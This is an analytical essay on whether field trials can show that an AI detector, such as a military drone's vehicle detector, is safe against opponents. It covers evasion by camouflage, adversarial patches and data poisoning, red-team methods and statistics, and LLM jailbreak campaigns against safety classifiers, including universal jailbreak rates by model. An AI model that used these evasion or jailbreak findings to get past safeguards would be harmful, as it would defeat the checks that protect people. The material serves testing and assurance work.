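All eight attempts succeeded, but the sample is small. If the attempts were independent, the method used to find an upper bound on the drone's miss rate gives a lower bound of 69 per cent on the Marines' success rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Counting each pair that shared a trick as one attempt leaves six attempts and lowers the bound to 61 per cent. Either rate of evasion is far too high for a sentry, but both figures apply only to that detector after six days of training data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and vision systems have improved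 further since then. A current detector would very probably detect a somersaulting man, but it would take a test to find out whether it would detect every disguise that eight motivated Marines could think of in a day.

The game suggests a better design for the drone team than a single large exercise. In an exercise, a crew that discovers on the second day that netting works will keep using it, so a hundred missed trucks may all result from one discovery. The team could instead recruit a series of truck crews, tell each about the detector, and give each an afternoon and a few hundred euros to defeat it. If 59 crews all failed, the team could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one crew in 20 would succeed. The claim would cover only crews like those recruited, with that budget and against that version of the detector.

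### Hit rates in a war

In Ukraine, both sides have had years to adapt to each other. Jamming often cuts the link between an attack drone and its pilot during the final approach, so developers have added AI software that locks on to a target and steers the drone the rest of the way. The enemy's next step is to make targets harder for the software to lock on to.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". That is a notable condition to hear from somebody who makes weapons, and an advertised hit rate can easily lose it. Suppose a developer advertises a hit rate of 80 per cent, measured on attacks against uncovered vehicles after the software has locked on. In use, jamming, weather and faults stop 30 per cent of the drones before they can lock on. Half of the vehicles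 have camouflage that cuts the hit rate to 20 per cent. The share of launched drones that hit something is then

0.7 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35

or 35 per cent. A commander who counts drones launched and a developer who counts attacks after lock-on could both be reporting honestly. To compare their figures, one would need to know what each of them counted as an attempt and how many targets had been covered.

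Camouflage can also become routine. At Fort Irwin, LeClair's platoon fitted sunshades over its armoured vehicles to thwart drones, as Russian and Ukrainian crews did early in the war. Crews may fit such covers only to hide a vehicle or keep a drone off its roof, but the covers also change how the vehicle looks to a detector from above. A detector trained on pictures of bare vehicles would then encounter covered ones almost every time, and q, the share of encounters in which the enemy has altered the scene, would be close to 1. Anyone who trains or tests a detector on pre-war pictures has to allow for these covers.

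### What the Pentagon's rules require

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for tests under realistic conditions that include an adversary's countermeasures. The directive is about weapons, so a drone that only looks for vehicles might fall outside it. Manual 5000.101 is much more detailed and also covers unarmed systems.

The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both groups measure performance in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three, represent operational conditions, and include some situations unlike the training data. If testers had tried the Air Force program on such a set, with missiles seen from directly above, they would have found its weakness before anybody relied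 on it.

Secret test data stop developers from fitting a model to the test, deliberately or not. They protect less against a truck crew that switches camouflage nets, because the pictures in the fourth set don't change until somebody adds new ones. The manual requires the set to grow over time, which helps if the additions keep including the enemy's latest tricks.

The manual covers attacks under live fire testing, which assesses how well equipment withstands enemy action and how much damage it inflicts. Those tests must include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, most of which correspond to attacks in the NIST survey. Testers are also supposed to get the training data and, through the acquisition contract, the model's design and trained parameters. With those they could mount white-box attacks, which few real enemies could. The manual is less strict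 about tests of the model on its own, which "may include" measuring its performance under adversarial attack. It also sets no minimum for the attackers' time or skill, so a programme could comply by testing for one afternoon with last year's adversarial patches.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the drone's vehicle detector, which learned from labelled pictures, but not the language-model agent that writes the evening report, although a truck crew can attack that agent with an email. The exclusion accurately reflects the state of the methods in December 2024, and it does not stop anyone from testing such an agent. But it leaves out the kind of AI that has since spread fastest, and a programme manager under time pressure could take it as permission to postpone testing.

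### SABER

DARPA is trying to supply the attackers that such tests need through its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to build an AI red team that can serve as a model, with its own tools and techniques, and to have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could field within one to three years. DARPA also wants the team to develop a process that the Pentagon can keep using after the programme ends.

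DARPA's reasoning resembles the drone team's problem. DARPA argues that most work on robustness has dealt with natural changes in conditions. Researchers who did study attacks tested them in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA therefore states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

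DARPA's statement is about the newer, computed attacks, not camouflage, decoys and jamming, which armies have used in war for generations. It does not show that fielded systems resist computed attacks, because hardly anyone has been in a position to try them, and an enemy who had succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. It also does not show that a printed patch would blind a drone in combat. Eight Marines defeated a detector on a training ground, but the detector was a prototype, and they used a box and a tree rather than a pattern computed against a model. DARPA's programme description sets out what the red team should do but reports no results.

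### Fewer people to check

While DARPA was planning to build up a red team, the Pentagon was cutting the office that oversees operational testing, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The office wrote Manual 5000.101 and reviews the test plans of programmes on its oversight list. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian workforce.

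Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) reports that the testing office shortened its oversight list in 2025, for several reasons, and restructured how it oversees programmes. GAO asks whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programmes outside the largest category, such as classified ones and those on the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and equipment that the forces want quickly. It also asks whether the director's existing authority over staffing is enough for the amount of oversight Congress expects.

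The Army, Navy and Air Force still run the tests through their own agencies, but the cuts affect how often someone outside the service checks whether a test was hard enough. Under Manual 5000.101, the director must approve any departure from the AI test procedures, but only for systems on the oversight list. A small drone with a vehicle detector could be left off the list because it is cheap and changes quickly. The service that wants the drone would then decide for itself how hard to try to fool the detector.

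Once a system is in use, other people have to notice its mistakes, and there are now fewer of them too. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent. The Pentagon also cut the team that assesses civilian casualties at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, from ten people to one.

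## The argument from field tests to safe operation, premise by premise

An official with little time to review the drone team's report should start with the assumptions that the team left unwritten. The outline of its assurance case packed most of them into one side claim, that the trials resembled operations in every respect that affects misses. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

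1. The trials represent operation: each situation came up about as often as it does in use.
2. The trials are independent of one another.
3. The reviewer noticed every miss.
4. The unit flies the same version of the detector that the team tested.
5. The surroundings do not respond to the detector.

Therefore the detector misses fewer than one vehicle in 1,000 in operation, with the 95 per cent confidence that 3,000 clean trials provide.

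The first premise is about the roads as they were when the team flew, and the fifth is that the match will continue to hold during the period of use. A team could merge the two by claiming that the trials represent all future operation, but nobody could check that claim.

### Whether the trials represent operation

The team can support the first premise with maps, weather records and logs of where the unit flies. The premise is often false even when no enemy interferes. Dong and colleagues point out that developers commonly collect equal amounts of data for every category, because they want the model to do well on all of them and may not know yet how people will use it.

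A weaker premise still supports a weaker conclusion. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in the trials, the miss rate in use is at most k times the rate in the trials. For the user who flies half of all passes along tree-lined lanes, k is 10, and the bound is still about one in 100. When the season or region changes, k is often similarly modest.

If one truck in 10,000 had netting during the trials, but crews fit it to 40 per cent of trucks once the system is in use, k is 4,000. The bound on the miss rate is then 400 per cent, so it places no limit on the rate. For a pattern that never appeared in the trials, no value of k is large enough.

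### How the team ran the trials

The premises about independence, noticed misses and the software version depend mostly on good testing practice. The team can support independence by spreading its flights at random over sites and days. If it flew ten passes a day and all the passes on a given day had the same result, 3,000 passes would count as only 300 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 1 per cent. A truck crew can make misses cluster in operation, for example by using the same net every day, but that does not affect the independence of trials that are already over.

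If the team's reviewers catch only half of all misses, a clean record supports a rate of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, so the argument still holds with a fairly careless reviewer. Relying on an outdated check is a harder error to correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, imagine engineers who checked their test oracle on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the check is no evidence of how the oracle handles the new ones. Similarly, a reviewer who had practised on vans might do badly with motorcycles.

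An enemy cannot interfere with the reviewer after the trials, but can keep the unit from noticing misses in operation. When netting hides a truck, the unit usually has no other record of it. The unit could therefore go a year without reporting a miss even if the netting hid every truck.

A checksum will show whether the unit has the version that the team tested. Updates often break this premise, and Lee and colleagues warn that outside suppliers may change a model without telling the system's owner. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, nobody can presume that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. For the drone, the team can fix this with little effort by running the new version on the recorded video of all 3,000 passes. A clean result restores the old bound, provided nobody used those recordings to train or adjust the new version.

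The checksum also protects against an enemy who swaps the file, but not against a backdoor planted before the trials, because the tested and deployed versions are then identical and both contain it.

### Whether the surroundings respond

Weather doesn't respond to a detector, but people may, even when they mean no harm. A driver who notices the drone might pull over under a tree to watch it. Such reactions can make vehicles easier or harder to detect. But a crew that wants to hide will keep the changes that cause misses and drop the rest.

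The 3,000 trials cannot support this premise, because nobody had a reason to hide during them. Supporting it would require evidence about whether the crews know of the drone, what they can afford, and what they lose when it finds them.

A weaker premise would also be enough here. Suppose crews can respond as they like, but no disguise within their means makes the detector miss more than a share s of the trucks using it. The overall miss rate then cannot exceed the larger of s and 0.001, however often crews use disguises. The team no longer has to guess that frequency, but it has to find s, which ordinary trials do not measure.

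| Premise | How it fails without an opponent | What an opponent adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials represent operation | New region or season | Situations that the trials left out, as often as the opponent likes |
| Trials are independent | Many passes in one day's weather | Nothing, once the trials are over |
| Reviewer noticed every miss | Unclear video or poor instructions | Nothing in the trials, but hidden misses in use |
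| Same version | Updates | Tampering with updates or training data |
| Surroundings do not respond | Curious drivers | Changes chosen because they cause misses |

Any of the five premises can fail even without an attack. A careful team can keep the first four true by its own efforts, but the fifth depends on people the team doesn't control. When the fifth fails, it usually causes the first to fail too.

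### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for getting assumptions like the fifth written down. In many assurance cases, the sub-claims only make the claim above them plausible. Bloomfield and Rushby want the sub-claims to entail it, so that anyone who accepts them has to accept the claim. If the sub-claims don't entail the claim, the writer adds a side claim to close the gap, even if it is at first only a placeholder to mark that something is missing.

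Their worked example closely resembles the drone team's case. It supports a reliability claim with random tests that produced no failures, as engineers do for certain nuclear systems. The first draft goes directly from the test report to a reliability figure. The analyst then separates the fact in the report, that the system passed N tests, from the statistical inference. This wording of the fact is too loose, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. A drone team that flew 3,030 passes with 30 misses could truthfully report 3,000 successes. So the analyst changes the wording to N successive tests without failure, and no other failures.

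Further doubts lead to sub-claims that the oracle is sound, that the test procedure is sound and that the tested software is the actual software. A side claim is that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing. These claims, together with the requirement that the tests follow the operational profile, cover roughly the first four premises of the drone argument. The example contains no claim about whether the surroundings respond. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a full theory of testing to have more sub-claims, but an engineer who copied the example unchanged would leave the same gap as the drone team.

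The method uses defeaters to find and record such gaps. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three kinds. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, as a video of a missed truck would. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a reviewer having fallen asleep. An undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the inference, so the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. Netting undercuts the drone team's argument because it weakens the inference from the record of 3,000 clean passes, though the record itself remains accurate.

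*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle a doubt about a claim, which it calls a defeater. Suppose a reviewer attaches the doubt "truck crews may hide from the detector" to the team's side claim. That claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top, now count as unsupported. If the team then puts netting on a truck and the detector misses the truck, the defeater is sustained. The team has to change the detector, change the claim, or accept the flaw as a residual risk, which it may do only if the risk is small enough.

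If the team thinks the doubt is unfounded, the team can try to refute it with a second defeater, such as "no crew knows that the drone exists". A reviewer could then object that people on the ground can hear the drone.

The case is complete only when its authors have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to advanced AI models. The rule pressures authors to dismiss doubts too easily, so *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that they record the reasoning, assumption and severity for each defeater. If the drone team dismissed netting because the crews had never heard of the drone, the card would show that assumption, and the team would reopen the question if it lost a drone behind enemy lines.

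None of this finds the defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby leave the systematic search for them to separate work. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops on the Adelard templates with defence officials and outside experts, but the list of defeaters for a camera still omits the attacker. A countercase, in which a different team argues that the top claim is false, may be more likely to identify the attacker as a defeater. That team's task resembles an attacker's because it needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

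Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest multiplying the confidence levels of independent sub-claims as a simple way to combine them. By this method, an official who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five premises is 77 per cent sure of all five. If the official is only 50 per cent sure that the surroundings will not respond, the total falls to 41 per cent, and being certain of the other four premises would raise it only to 50 per cent. Such figures are rough at best. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 published methods for calculating confidence, all of which could produce implausible results.

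### No evidence, or no bound

Sofia and colleagues claim that nominal validation gives "no evidence" about an active adversary. This is a stronger claim than that it gives no bound on the miss rate under attack. The weaker claim is correct for any disguise that the trials left out, because no miss rate can be ruled out for a disguise that was never tested.

Whether the trials are evidence at all depends on what counts as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby require it to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and discuss a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim. For a claim c and evidence e, it is

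[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Let c be the claim that the detector copes with netting. If performance on bare and netted trucks were unrelated, the measure would be zero and "no evidence" would be right. But a detector that is poor at recognising trucks in general would probably do badly on both. Suppose 60 per cent of detectors that cope with netting would have a clean record, and 40 per cent of those that don't. The measure is then 0.2, and someone who began with even odds on c would raise its probability to 60 per cent. The clean record is therefore some evidence for c, but not enough to rely on.

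A component that does better in ordinary trials can also be less robust against an opponent. Dong and colleagues trained two versions of a sign detector for a small ground robot, one normally and one on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. On ordinary images, the normal version had an average precision of 0.98, compared with about 0.81 for the other. A team that chose between them by an ordinary field test would probably pick the less robust one.

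So it is too strong to say in general that the trials provide no evidence of safety under attack, but they provide less than the length of the record suggests. They show that the camera, the software and the detector work together, which is also necessary under attack. They do not establish a limit on how often a disguise will succeed, and without knowing how the detector was trained, we can't be sure whether a better record in ordinary trials should make us more or less hopeful about its performance under attack.

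### A model that includes robustness

The reliability model of Dong and colleagues tries to do better than a count of passes by testing what happens around each recorded input. It divides all possible inputs into small cells. For images, a cell is one picture together with all its slight variations. The probability of an error on the next input is then a weighted sum, like the drone's overall miss rate:

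λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + …

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong.

The assessor first makes the cells small enough that everything in one cell has the same true label. This relies on an earlier finding that images of different things lie well apart in real datasets. The assessor then estimates each Opᵢ from a smoothed map of where recorded inputs fell. To estimate each λᵢ, the assessor draws random variations within the cell and counts errors. Finally, the assessor adds up the products of Opᵢ and λᵢ and calculates the uncertainty.

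Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on two classes of points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gives an error rate of 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises it to 0.49 per cent, because the errors lie near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common. But the classifier got 1.8 per cent of ordinary test points wrong, more than three times the weighted estimate. One possible reason is that, for cells with no recorded data, the method takes the "true" label from a majority vote of the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method counts it as right.

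Real images have far too many cells to check. For images from a simulated underwater vehicle, the researchers compressed each one to eight numbers, estimated the profile in that compressed space and tested a random sample of cells.

The model is an advance for ordinary use, but an adaptive opponent violates at least three of the seven assumptions that Dong and colleagues state.

One premise is that the recorded data represent the operational profile. A netted truck differs substantially from a bare truck, so it falls in a cell with little or no data and gets almost no weight.

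Another premise is that inputs within a cell are spread evenly, as they might be with random camera noise. Suppose 10 per cent of scenes lie in cells where one variation in 1,000 causes a miss, and the other scenes are safe. Noise then causes a miss in one scene in 10,000. An attacker who could find and produce the bad variation every time would succeed in 10 per cent of scenes, a thousand times as often. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the share of bad inputs in a cell, not just whether one exists, because hardly any model is free of them and some risk is tolerable in every application. That measure is sensible when inputs vary by chance, but an attacker with enough access needs only one bad input.

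The model also treats a cell's probability as independent of its error rate. But crews look for cells with high error rates and make them more common, so probability rises with error rate. The best cells for an attacker are those with consistent errors, which are also the ones the majority vote can mislabel.

Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile during operation and watching for sudden changes. That could help against netting, because the estimate needs only the pictures, not the trucks' true positions. The change would still take some time, and some netted trucks, to show up.

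### Replies in defence of the trials

Attacks may be too rare to matter. This is a good reply for a farmer who uses the drone to count his own tractors, since nobody gains by hiding them. A military unit would have to show how rare attacks are. If netting works half the time, crews would have to use it in fewer than one encounter in 5,000 to add less than a tenth to the bound of one miss in 1,000. The rate would also have to stay that low after the unit starts flying the drone, when crews have more reason to hide from it. It is therefore much safer to rely on attacks being rare when nobody has a motive to hide than when crews have not yet heard of the drone.

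A second reply is that systems in long public use already meet hostile people. Robotaxis have met protesters with traffic cones, and the companies' crash figures include any crashes that vandals and pranksters have caused. The record is therefore evidence about opponents of that kind, but weaker evidence about people with more skill or other aims. KataGo's years of public play, for example, did not expose the weaknesses that a trained adversary exploited.

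Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain how operating experience can justify increasing confidence. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about even. If assessors were already 95 per cent sure that it contained no critical faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure. They can therefore approve a few aircraft for a few months, and use that experience to justify the next step. This reasoning works when failures depend on inputs that arise by chance. When the system has an opponent, years without failure may only mean that nobody has attacked it yet. Operators could make the record far more informative by counting serious attempted attacks as well as operating hours.

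A team could instead exclude attack from the operational design domain by declaring that the detector is only for vehicles that nobody has disguised. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show what such an exclusion costs. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany and may fail at most 0.2 per cent of the time. With 100,000 test images and a very strict confidence level of 99.99 per cent, it passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. But a car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Since nobody can test everything outside the intended scope, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there:

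failure probability ≤ (failure rate within scope) × (1 − share outside) + share outside

If 0.05 per cent of uses fall outside the scope, the component has to achieve about 0.15 per cent within it.

The same arithmetic applies to disguised trucks. If they make up 1 per cent of encounters and the team excludes them, the bound on the overall miss rate is about 1.1 per cent. If the team instead keeps them in scope and finds that netting works half the time, the bound is 0.6 per cent. Excluding trucks with netting from the tests does not keep them off the road. The exclusion would help if something enforced it, such as a fence and a guard around the site where the drone flies.

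The most reasonable reply is that security can have a separate case, because safety and security engineers have different skills and a threat analysis needs information about opponents that a test team lacks. This division works if the safety engineers state exactly what their case assumes, here that nobody alters the scene to fool the detector, and the security engineers include that statement among the claims of their own case. But if the security team considers only passwords, radio links and software updates, it could overlook netting, which doesn't involve breaking into a computer. The safety team, meanwhile, would treat netting as an attack and leave it to the security team. Each case could then be sound on its own terms, but neither would account for the truck.

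### Accidents and attacks in civil standards

The main standards for automated vehicles split the work in much this way. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions are inadequate although nothing has broken, as when a camera does not work properly in low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The current edition dates from 2022, and ISO has approved a project to revise it with the same exclusions.

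UL 4600, a standard for safety cases, has a different scope. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* requires a security plan and leaves most details of information security to other documents, but it does cover foreseeable misuse and abuse, and physical attacks. Its example is damage to a sensor, so a developer might dispute whether a printed pattern counts, but the wording is broad enough to include one. The third edition, published in March 2023, added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats those two standards as complements to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which it considers insufficient for higher levels of automation.

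ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, requires developers to write what amounts to a threat model. They must work out how attackers could cause harm, including injury, and how feasible each attack is, for instance in terms of time, expertise and equipment. The standard prescribes no particular technical solution, so whether anyone considers stickers on a stop sign depends on the analysts. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification that ISO may later develop into a full standard, adapts vehicle safety engineering to AI components and concentrates on their errors and inadequate outputs.

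Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults as well as attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. The attempts it names include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, and the latter would cover adversarial stickers and netting.

| Document | Accidental causes | Hostile causes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate functions, foreseeable misuse | Excluded | 2022 edition, revision approved |
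| UL 4600 | Covered in the safety case | Physical attacks included; security plan required | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Not its subject | Threat analysis required | Published in 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Not its main subject | Published in 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors and faults | Poisoning and deceptive inputs named | Law since 2024, with later start dates for high-risk systems |

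The Act originally applied these duties to many high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems that count as high-risk because of their use. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or to drones covered by EU aviation law, but lawmakers are supposed to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those products.

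A marked stop sign shows why the division is awkward. The marks may come from rust, graffiti or someone trying to cause a crash. If they look the same, the detector will respond to them in the same way, so a single test could cover all three causes. The causes differ in how often engineers should expect them. An engineer working under ISO 21448 would test for rust and could leave out attacks, even though testing an attacker's stickers might reveal a weakness that graffiti also triggers.

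The example drone fits none of these documents well. UL intends UL 4600 to cover lightweight drones, but only when they operate without human intervention. The ISO documents are for road vehicles, and the AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military use. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a carmaker to write down who might attack a car and how. No civil standard requires the drone team to do the same for truck crews, so its customer would have to put that requirement in the contract.

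## Evidence that can be added to field tests

Suppose the contract requires the detector to work against truck crews who try to fool it, each with one afternoon, a few hundred euros and no access to the detector. The drone team needs evidence about those crews, which another 3,000 ordinary passes would not provide. The team could hire people to attack the detector, or prove that certain changes to a picture cannot fool it. It could also watch for unusual inputs during operation, limit the damage from a missed detection, and bring the drone into service gradually.

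### When a red team finds nothing

If a red team hides a truck from the detector, it has shown that the detector can fail. A red team that finds nothing may have faced a strong detector or may just be bad at attacking. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should shift an assessor's belief. Let q₁ be the chance that one red-team campaign succeeds against a weak system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably strong one. After n independent campaigns without success, the odds that the system is weak change by the factor

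[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a red team breaks 90 per cent of weak detectors and 10 per cent of strong ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that a detector is weak by nine. If it breaks 90 per cent of weak detectors and 85 per cent of strong ones, a failed campaign divides those odds by only 1.5. Kaur concludes that a red team's attack success rate is a poor measure of how informative its tests are, because it does not show how well the team distinguishes weak systems from strong ones. The drone team could estimate both rates by having the red team attack detectors whose weaknesses the drone team already knows.

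A fixed list of attacks gives little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a language model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. This result divides the odds that its harm rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent by about 14, but it divides the odds that the rate is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent by only 1.3.

The attackers' skill also has a large effect. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026 with jailbreaks built from 67 known techniques. A program made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

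| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 expert jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the last two models, if one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls this "not a certificate of safety". The tests left out adaptive attacks, which broke the 12 published defences. The automatic grader also missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreak attempts in a hand-checked sample. If it missed them at the same rate across all requests, a jailbreak would have had to work on about 98 per cent of requests, rather than 75 per cent, to count as universal.

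### No natural stopping rule

Anthropic has published several rounds of red teaming on filters that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the red-teamers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of a set of target questions. They found four such methods against an older system, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. Against its successor they found one, which took 100 hours. If everyone had stopped after 99, Anthropic would have recorded no universal jailbreak. (The successor also received only a third as many queries, so the comparison flatters it somewhat.)

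Participants in the paid programme failed to break a third version, which takes less compute to run, in 569,000 queries. Experts outside the programme then broke it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing. That is good evidence that finding one is hard for people like those participants, but the third version had also gone unbroken until people outside the programme tested it.

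With ordinary trials, the drone team can calculate in advance that it needs 2,995 clean passes. It cannot calculate how many red-team hours would be enough, because attackers learn as they go and any of them may think of a new type of attack. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of an AI system's capabilities can establish lower bounds but not upper ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though finding them in some models takes its experts more and more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a risk may be high even if a red team did not find it, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

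The drone team can use the threat model to decide when to stop testing. If a truck crew has one afternoon to disguise its truck, the team could give experienced attackers a copy of the detector and three weeks, then report the result along with those conditions. "Four experts with a copy of the detector found no working disguise under 300 euros in three weeks" is a limited claim, but a customer can judge whether it is enough.

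Successful attacks are also useful because they show where a model fails. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* describes using them to set the model's operating limits. If netting defeats a drone's model from 120 metres but seldom from 60, the drone's makers could lower its maximum height. Advai sells this kind of testing and calls it the gold standard, but admits that it is not exhaustive and that customers must keep repeating it.

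### From attackers' effort to expected harm

Three weeks without a successful attack might be reassuring for one use but worthless for another. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects red-team effort to how much harm a developer should expect. In its hypothetical example, a developer has an AI assistant that could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, do something very dangerous.

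Members of a red team try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. The red-teamers keep their accounts because constant bans would disrupt the experiment. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to a member's total whenever the system would have banned them.

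The developer then estimates how much the safeguards delay a novice. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards, as functions of time. The novice eventually has the same chance of success, but has to work longer for it.

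For example, a novice who makes 60 requests at two a day takes 30 days and might have a 10 per cent chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes another 70 days, the same chance takes 100 days. Suppose 40 novices in 100 would persist for 30 days, but only five for 100 days. Counting only those who persist, the safeguards reduce the expected successes from 4 per 100 attempts to 0.5. If novices without any assistant would achieve 0.3, the assistant is responsible for the remaining 0.2. The developer multiplies this rate by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success, then compares the resulting expected harm with a threshold.

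Someone could publish a universal jailbreak the day after release, so the developer keeps the red team working and promises to fix problems or restrict access within a month. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crosses the threshold three months after such a jailbreak is published, because novices need time to use it. They acknowledge that this approach would not work for harms that take only a few days.

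*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and for seldom measuring what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Clymer and colleagues' model includes that measurement as an input, but they use expert estimates for it. They also rely on experts to judge whether the requests are representative and whether their model's assumptions are cautious enough, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that it was hard to put a number on confidence even in an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. AISI helped write the safeguards case, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents that case as one of several possible paths.

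The model also treats attempts as independent. That would be a poor assumption for truck crews, because once one expert finds a net that works, every crew can buy it.

### What a certificate covers

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that holds however clever the attacker is. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and takes the classifier's most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than

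R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because noise blurs the difference between the original picture and the altered one. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the two sets of noisy copies overlap so much that an answer with 99 per cent of the votes in one set cannot lose its majority in the other. The program has to estimate pA by sampling for each picture, and the arithmetic is the same as for a test record with no failures. If the program labels all 299 noisy copies of a picture "truck", pA is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence.

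The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so the size is √3, or 1.73, which is already outside the radius. If a truck fills 800 pixels and netting shifts each of their 2,400 colour values by 0.1, the size is 0.1 × √2,400, or 4.9, more than four times the radius. The certificate is useful against faint changes spread across a picture, which truck crews have no way of making.

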